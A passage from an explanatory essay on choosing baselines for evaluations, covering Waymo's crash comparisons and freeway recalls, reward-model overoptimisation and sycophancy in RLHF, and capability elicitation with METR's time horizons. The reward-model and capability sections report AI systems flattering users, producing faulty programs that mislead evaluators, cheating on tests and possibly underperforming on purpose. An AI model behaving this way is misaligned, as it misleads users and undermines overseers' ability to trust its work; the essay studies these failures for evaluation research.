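The car beats the first two baselines but not the others. It has 200 injury crashes over 100 million miles. That is 100 fewer than if those miles had been average driving, but 50 more than if they had all been sober, attentive driving. The car breaks even if about one in 30 of the miles it replaces would have had a drunk or distracted driver.

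Waymo's real injury-crash rate would be higher than that of attentive drivers only if attentive drivers crashed less than 18% as often as the average driver. That is possible, but the gap in the table is much smaller.

### Disengagement and crash reports

People have often judged driverless cars by cruder numbers than Waymo's comparison, which at least includes miles driven and a rate for human drivers. For years California required companies testing driverless cars to report "disengagements", the times when the software gave up control or the human test driver took over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why even accurate disengagement reports cannot rank companies by safety. Each company chose its own routes, vehicles and style of testing, and the reports omitted some testing, such as tests outside California and in simulation. A company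 that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than a reckless company, and will probably have fewer crashes.

Crash reports are closer to what people care about, but the reports NHTSA requires from companies are published without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. A company with 30 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower rate than one with 10 crashes in a million, though it reports three times as many crashes. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available.

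The reports also include many very minor collisions. In 41% of the Waymo collisions with another vehicle or an object, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Most human drivers would never call the police about such a collision, so comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would count Waymo's minor collisions but leave out most of the similar ones involving human drivers.

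*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require the missing mileage, so it can cover every company that files reports. This comparison does not show whether a company crashes more or less often than people do. A company with 20% of its crashes at intersections, compared with 40% for human drivers, would still have more intersection crashes per mile if it crashed three times as often overall.

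Lin and colleagues want evaluators to state the claim first and then work out what data it needs. They also point out that independence is difficult because the company usually has the best data and an interest in the result. Waymo partly addresses this by publishing its mileage by area and the identifiers of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

### The freeway closures of 2026

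An injury-crash rate leaves out dangerous driving that injures no one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in April and May when Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, where the cars drove past signs closing the ramps. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day, and there the cars drove between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

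*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had closed-lane incidents again in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 6 November, a Waymo also tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo paused its freeway service in other states too.

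Waymo says that the eleven closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they did not affect the 82% figure. A collision would not have affected it either, because the comparison covers only surface streets. Eleven incidents without a collision also do not show that the danger was small. If the incidents were independent and equally risky, that record would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of collision as high as 24% in each incident.

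The incidents were probably not independent, which also can't be seen from an average. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of each other, but Waymo's cars share software, and seven of them made much the same mistake on 18 May. The 271 million miles also combine many versions of that software, so a good overall record is weak evidence of how a new version will perform on a kind of road where the company has limited experience.

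Other recalls concern similar gaps. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that let cars drive on past school buses whose red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the fix worked, because most of the violations came after it. In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls that each appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One followed a collision and concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. The other concerns the closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

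Someone could defend Waymo by comparing it with human drivers, but no one seems to have a good figure for how often people drive into closed lanes. California imposed its ban without one, and will lift it only if Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, regardless of how the average driver performs.

### Which baseline for which decision

The argument for comparing driverless cars with the average driver is that this comparison tracks lives saved. If driverless cars crash less than the typical mix of drivers they replace, fewer people get hurt, and an injury is no less serious because a below-average driver caused it. Waiting for a better car can also mean that more people get hurt. A RAND Corporation study cited by Waymo modelled an early launch of cars only slightly safer than people and a later launch of much safer ones, and found that the early launch could prevent more harm. In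 *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, objects that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

But the average driver is a low bar, as Streetsblog USA complained in its headline on the IIHS results. No city would license a taxi driver because he is safer than a group that includes drunk drivers. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. In the illustrative table, a passenger who would have driven home sober takes on extra risk by using the driverless car, even if the city as a whole has fewer crashes. And a car that is safer than the average driver may still have a fault that its maker could cheaply fix, such as driving between cones.

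These arguments are about different decisions. A city deciding whether a service reduces injuries should compare it with the travel it replaces, and the average driver is a reasonable stand-in when better data are missing. An engineer deciding whether a new version is ready should use something stricter, because the alternative is usually to delay the release and fix the fault, with the old version still on the road. Waymo itself keeps the two apart. It says that the comparison with average drivers does not establish that its cars are "safe enough", and leaves that judgement to a separate case it makes before release. (Tests of language models raise the same choice, between ordinary people and experts.)

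### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

The argument for comparing driverless cars with the average driver is about saving lives, but Waymo has not driven far enough to report a separate result for fatal crashes. Assuming a round figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 2.7 in the distance Waymo has covered. An equally dangerous car would cover that distance without a fatal crash about 7% of the time, so even a record of no fatal crashes would fall just short of the usual 95% standard for showing that the car is safer. Meeting that standard would take about 300 million miles with no fatal crash, or about 474 million with one. A car only 20% safer than human drivers would need more than 5 billion miles to have an even chance of meeting it.

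This part of the dispute is about estimation, and more driving will settle it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made the same point when Waymo had driven far less, warning that zero or few serious crashes could only put bounds on its performance. For now, Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, and has had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That is strong evidence about the combined category but weaker evidence about deaths alone, since a car could be very good at avoiding broken legs at 25 miles an hour and less good at avoiding the rarer crashes that kill.

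Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

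## Reward models: predicting human approval and aiming at it

Researchers comparing driverless cars with human drivers can at least count crashes. Chatbot developers have no similar count, because most bad advice leaves no record. Instead, they show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choice. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

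Training with a reward model can fail in two ways. The reward model may predict people's choices badly, which is an estimation error. Or it may predict them well, but the target is wrong because people's approval is not what the developer wants.

### From choices to scores

A rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to produce a single number, its score for an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

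probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices raters made. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the penalty for each pair as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, a model that scored A two points above B receives a penalty of 0.13, while a model that scored B two points above A receives 2.13.

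A developer can use a trained reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to each prompt, and the user sees the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods cause drift from the original chatbot, which developers measure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to limit the drift.

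Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the reward used in training, the approval of real people, and the thing the developer truly wants, such as a program that works. If all three are on the same scale, they fit the equation that separates estimation error from a wrong target:

training reward − true quality = (training reward − human approval) + (human approval − true quality)

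More choices by the same raters will shrink the first bracket, but not the second.

### Optimising too hard against an imperfect prediction

Measuring the first bracket is expensive because it requires human judgements of an enormous number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with an earlier OpenAI reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on nine-tenths of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold score changed.

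At first both scores went up. After a while the gold score levelled off and fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score starts at zero. The constant a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it reaches a²/(4b). At twice that distance, d = a/b, the score is back to zero, and any further optimisation makes the answers worse than the original chatbot's.

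Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 24 million would bring the score back to zero. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves to d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers. The developer can then optimise harder, but the gold score still falls past the new peak.

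Those values of a and b are invented, but the curve's shape is well supported. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model.

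Larger reward models had a smaller b, and the change was smooth enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak from the model's size. More data also helped, but the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of data.

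These results are what an estimation error should produce, but the experiment could not have shown anything else, because the gold model was correct by definition. If it favored long answers, the experiment counted long answers as better. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since real raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. With real raters, true quality could peak earlier than the curve suggests, or fall from the start.

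### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This early assessment included no figures, so it does not show how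 much of the sycophancy came from the new signal.

The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

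As far as anyone can tell, the trial correctly showed that users liked the model. A trial ten times the size would have shown this more precisely and given OpenAI even more reason to release the model. But the trial and the new reward signal both measured whether people were pleased at the time, so the trial could not reveal that a model pleased people too much. OpenAI already had a better target in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy, but the company wasn't measuring sycophancy before release.

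### How a small bias grows

A reward model can predict raters' approval perfectly and still make a chatbot more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows this by assuming unlimited data, which removes estimation error.

Suppose a user states something false, and raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the mistake 60% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β is how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the original chatbot agreed with the false statement 30% of the time, the new one agrees 39% of the time when β is 1, and 76% when β is 5. The chatbot can therefore end up agreeing with the mistake most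 of the time even though the raters' preference was mild and the reward model predicted it exactly.

Whether this happens in practice depends on which answers the reward model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. When they applied best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others.

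It is less clear that raters generally prefer a chatbot that agrees with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, raters picked the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website compare answers from two models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right and there was nothing wrong with agreeing.

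The three collections differ most when users make mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, HH-RLHF's raters favoured it by 3.4, and Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are worse judges of answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception behind the question. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, as do people who press thumbs-up in ChatGPT. Chatbot Arena's figure fits the conjecture, but the three collections differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

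Not all sycophancy comes from training on approval. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without further training.

### Training that misled the people checking it

Flattery is fairly easy to spot when someone looks for it. Wen and colleagues asked whether training on human approval can also make a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write and run their own tests.

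Training barely changed how often the models were right. It changed the evaluators' judgements a great deal:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
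| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Laziness does not explain this, because they spent slightly longer on each of the trained models' programs than on the untrained models' and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the few tests evaluators had time to write. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its errors were easier to spot.

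The programming task nearly isolates the effect of aiming at the wrong target. Wen and colleagues had too little data to train a reward model for it, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose easy tests because evaluators mostly wrote easy tests themselves. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' ratings. Two evaluators' ratings correlated at 0.63 with each other, so the reward predicted an evaluator's ratings nearly as well as another evaluator's ratings did. Training on it still taught the model to write programs that fail the harder tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing every test, correctness improved and the model misled evaluators far less often.

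Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious doubts about the passage results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward model was never given the passage, and that the model in training was given only the beginning of it. In 86% to 88% of cases, that excerpt did not contain enough information to answer the question, so training could only teach the model to make its answers sound right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using the full passages, a newer language model and room for it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer went up while accuracy went down.

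They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they tested only one of the three set-ups. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's side, which argues that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check it. That may describe some companies, but readers of the original paper would have expected a more ordinary set-up.

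The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the result comes from ten students, and the rise in their error rates only just reached statistical significance. Training on approval can probably make mistakes harder to catch, though how often it does so in a well-run company is unknown.

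### Goodhart's law, sorted by fault

All of these cases fall under Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The last column of the table gives the usual fault behind each one.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with a reward model | Usual fault |
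|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks the luckiest errors | The best of 1,000 answers is partly the most overrated | Estimate |
| Extremal | The score stops tracking the goal at extreme values | Longer answers were better in the training data, and the chatbot now writes far longer ones | Estimate |
| Causal | Score and goal rise together, but pushing up the score does not move the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, so the chatbot pads | Reference point |
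| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the score | A program passes the checker's tests and little else | Reference point |

Regressional errors are the easiest to correct. If true quality and the error in the score are independent and follow bell curves, an answer's expected quality is its score shrunk towards the average by a factor equal to the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. For example, if quality has a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1, the score has a variance of 4 and the factor is 3/4. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 3 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends this kind of correction, which applies Bayes' rule. Answers with higher scores are still better on average.

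Gao and colleagues therefore needed another explanation for the fall in their gold score, and they mainly blame the extremal variant. As optimisation continues, the chatbot produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimising too hard is merely useless or actively harmful depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large.

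Padding is harder to classify. If raters recognize it as padding, new comparisons that include padded answers will train the reward model to stop rewarding it, which means the error was one of estimation. If padding impresses raters, more comparisons will only confirm that they like it. The remedy depends on whether the law is acting on the link between the reward model and the raters or on the link between the raters and the truth.

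Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial variant with a possibly untrue story from colonial India. The British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. An official could have counted the dead snakes accurately and still learned nothing about how many live ones were left. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. Wen's programming model did something that looks similar, but this required only a reward for passing easy tests, not aims of its own.

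### Better predictions of what raters want

Reward models still make many mistakes. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 of them on 1,865 prompts, mostly by asking them to pick the one correct answer from four. The best model averaged 84.1%, where guessing would give about 25%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers, but 66.3% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Most answers were judged by whether they were correct, not by whether raters liked them, so a reward model that perfectly imitated careless raters would do badly. The scores therefore mix errors in predicting raters' approval with errors in the raters' own judgment.

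A high score on this test suite does not guarantee a good chatbot either. Malik and colleagues found that training can go much worse when the reward model and the chatbot come from different model families. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their judgements, also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from usefulness in training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), better reasoning does not necessarily make a reward model harder to exploit.

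The obvious remedy is to collect more comparisons, especially of answers that the chatbot has only recently started to write. Gao and colleagues estimate what a developer gains by splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model for each. Under simplifying assumptions, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, but requires twice as many extra rounds as the previous doubling. Under this formula, extra rounds do not reduce regressional error. They also won't correct for a shared taste for flattery if the same sort of people make the new comparisons.

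Another remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. The developer takes their average score and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, so that the chatbot gains little from answers they disagree about. *RewardUQ* compared several ways of measuring reward models' uncertainty and found that the size of the reward model and the model it started from mattered most. According to the title of a 2023 paper cited in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), ensembles "Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking". Reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. The penalty also does little to discourage flattery if nearly all raters like it, because every reward model will correctly and confidently predict that they do.

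A developer can also optimise less. In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the chatbot from going so far past the peak but did not make the peak higher. Knowing where to stop requires some measurement of true quality. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes using a small number of such measurements to set the strength of optimisation, because developers cannot collect them at will. Staying close to the starting point is not always safe. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes a case in which a more cautious first stage of training led to more exploitation of the reward in the next stage, when the model reached answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. Caution also helps little when the target is wrong. In the example with the 60% preference, even mild optimisation raised sycophancy from 30% to 39%.

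### Better targets than approval

Raters who know more approve of fewer mistakes, so it helps to give them more time, the whole passage instead of an extract, or a full set of tests to run. Experts can notice things that ordinary users miss, as OpenAI's testers did. But on some tasks even experts can't tell a good answer from a bad one. They are also expensive, so developers can collect fewer labels from them, which makes it harder for the reward model to predict their judgments.

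AI systems can help with the judging, or do it alone by following written criteria. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this, since a judge that follows explicit rules need not inherit the raters' biases. Such a judge can still have biases of its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, among them supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small model on criteria that stressed these values and compared it with one trained on criteria that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect was small even though the values were chosen to produce it, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, the criteria looked harmless enough that a developer could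 easily have written them in good faith.

Later outcomes are sometimes a better guide than first impressions. In its first statement on the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A developer could ask users a month later whether the advice had worked. But many would not reply, and those who did might credit the chatbot for results that came from luck or a friend's help. Some would still believe the flattery. Waiting a month is also difficult when a company wants to release an update within days.

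A written specification lets a developer define the behaviour it wants without asking whether people like it. OpenAI had one, but it did not help until somebody tested the model against it. After the episode, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests and said that it would block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. These changes should catch the same mistake next time, but they will not catch faults that nobody has thought to test for, as OpenAI acknowledges. To find those, the company now plans to give more weight to people who try the model and notice something odd.

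Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction: subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. They work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy worse. In the example above, it would be 0.41 points, which exactly cancels the raters' bias, so the chatbot would still agree with the false statement 30% of the time, as it did before training. They have not yet tested the correction in training. To apply it, a developer must know which beliefs are false and be able to detect agreement automatically, including when the chatbot agrees by leaving out awkward facts. The detector will make mistakes, and a chatbot trained against it may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

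## Capability tests: how hard the testers try and whom they compare with

Tests of what a model can do, such as break into a computer or carry out a research project, often underestimate its abilities. Reward models, by contrast, tend to overrate the chatbots trained against them. A model that solves a task has shown that it has the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have misread the instructions, run out of time or needed a tool that the testers didn't provide.

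A test score is usually a lower bound on the model's ability at that kind of task. Elicitation is the effort testers make to raise the score towards the model's true ability. They can't easily tell when they have reached it, because a better prompt may later turn some failures into successes.

(Some scores are too high. A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5. METR has people check suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary.)

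### Prompts, tools, training and computing budget

Prompting is the kind of elicitation that takes the least effort. Testers can write clearer instructions, show the model a worked example or remind it to check its answer. They can also give the model tools. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. With a scaffold, a model that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and try again.

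Fine-tuning, a further round of training, can get a model used to an unfamiliar kind of task. It can also remove refusals, which look like failures in the results even when the model can do the task. Finally, testers can pay for more computing, which lets the model reason for longer, take more steps or make several attempts.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a new model. The testers first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run it six times on each task in a larger, separate set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Keeping the sets apart stops the testers from tuning the set-up to the tasks they will report on. Afterwards they check whether the model ran short of its text allowance. The description gives no scores from before and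 after the tuning, so readers can't tell how much the tuning raised the scores or whether more of it would have helped.

METR's 2025 results for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how much repeated attempts raise a score. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed ones half the time, a single attempt would score about 50%. Keeping the best of several attempts would raise that to about 67%.

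Even that may be too low. If a model makes n independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a task 10% of the time would fail six times in a row 53% of the time, and testers would probably conclude that it can't do the task. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 88%. The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one. A hacker usually can, because a password either works or doesn't, but a person who asks for a research plan may not know which of 20 is the good one.

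A model that recognises a test could also underperform deliberately. The estimate of its abilities would then be too low, and repeating the test wouldn't correct it, so testers need other evidence. For GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. It also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR summarised OpenAI's assurances, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. Outsiders can't easily check such assurances, but if they were false, there would be a record of the company giving them.

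### Whose result the score should estimate

More elicitation always seems better if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. But most decisions depend on what some particular person will get out of it. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks. These invented scores are all for the same model:

| Whose result | How testers would run the model | Tasks solved |
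|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | Public chatbot, one attempt, refusals left in | 6% |
| A determined criminal group | Refusals removed, common hacking tools, many attempts | 25% |
| The developer | Refusals removed, best tools, fine-tuning, large budget | 38% |
| A criminal group a year later | As above, with next year's tools | 45% |

The first figure is the wrong one for a limit on misuse, however precisely an analyst measures it, because the people the limit is meant to stop will not behave like ordinary users. With 10,000 attempts by ordinary users, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point, and the model would appear to be far below the limit.

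The ordinary user's figure suits a company that wants to know whether a chatbot will help its customers. The developer's own result matters for estimating how much AI might speed up work inside the company, where staff have the best tools and already have access to the model. The figure for a year later matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't recall it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can test again as tools improve.

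Anthropic dropped two fixed rules for capability tests in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One called for 1% of compute to go to elicitation, and the other for a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. Testers instead had to match the effort that potential adversaries were likely to make, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results.

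Anthropic reasoned that specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and that the science of testing was too immature to say confidently how large a buffer should be. Those are reasons to distrust the old estimates, but the new requirement also changed the target. A fixed share of compute ties the testers' effort to the size of the model, whereas attackers' effort depends on their own resources. A company could also comply by spending the whole 1% on bad prompts.

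The sixfold buffer was meant to allow for later progress. If it means a factor of six in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, how long it lasts depends on the pace of research. At ninefold growth a year, which the policy uses as an example elsewhere, the buffer would last about ten months, and at twentyfold growth it would last about seven. In 2024 Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full tests from three months of improvements after training to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

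The change made the requirement harder to check. Anyone with access to the accounts can see whether a company spent 1% of its compute, but deciding how much effort to expect of an adversary takes judgement, and the company making that judgement has an incentive to assume a weak adversary. Anthropic has since become more specific about which adversaries it means. In the version of its policy in force since July 2026, one threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. The policy also recommends that developers consider two routes to misuse, through their products and through stolen weights. A thief can retrain the model to stop refusing, so testing a model that still refuses would underestimate what the thief could do.

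### METR's time horizon

Most capability scores are percentages, which are hard to relate to decisions. If a model solves 62% of a test suite, it is hard to tell what it could do for a hacker or a research team. METR instead measures how long the tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure the model's own working time, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

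METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^b)

When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the probability is 50%. The constant b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete 80% of three-hour tasks, but it should reach 99% only on tasks of seven minutes or less. A manager who needs near-certainty and hears "12 hours" could delegate tasks that are far too long. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but says that measuring a 99% one would take many more very short tasks.

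In the GPT-5 example, keeping the best of several attempts raised success on roughly two-hour tasks from 50% to 67%. On this curve with b equal to 1, this has the same effect as doubling the horizon, even though the model is unchanged.

The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, but the curve was close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An overseer who tracks progress by counting doublings treats these unequal steps as equal.

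### Which people set the time

To calculate time horizons, METR needs to know how long tasks take humans, and it mostly measures this by paying people to do the tasks as fast as they can. These people are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and they usually have the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

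The people METR compares models with have never seen the task before. METR likens them to a new employee or a freelance contractor, and expects that someone who already knew the project would be faster. If the people who maintain the code needed a third of the time, a 12-hour horizon measured against newcomers would be a 4-hour horizon measured against the maintainers, even though the model would solve exactly the same tasks.

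Neither figure is a mistake. The newcomers' figure suits a company choosing between an AI system and a contractor, while a company that wants to know whether AI could replace its own engineers needs the maintainers' figure. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial were maintainers of this kind, which may help to explain why AI tools slowed them down despite doing respectably on METR's tasks.

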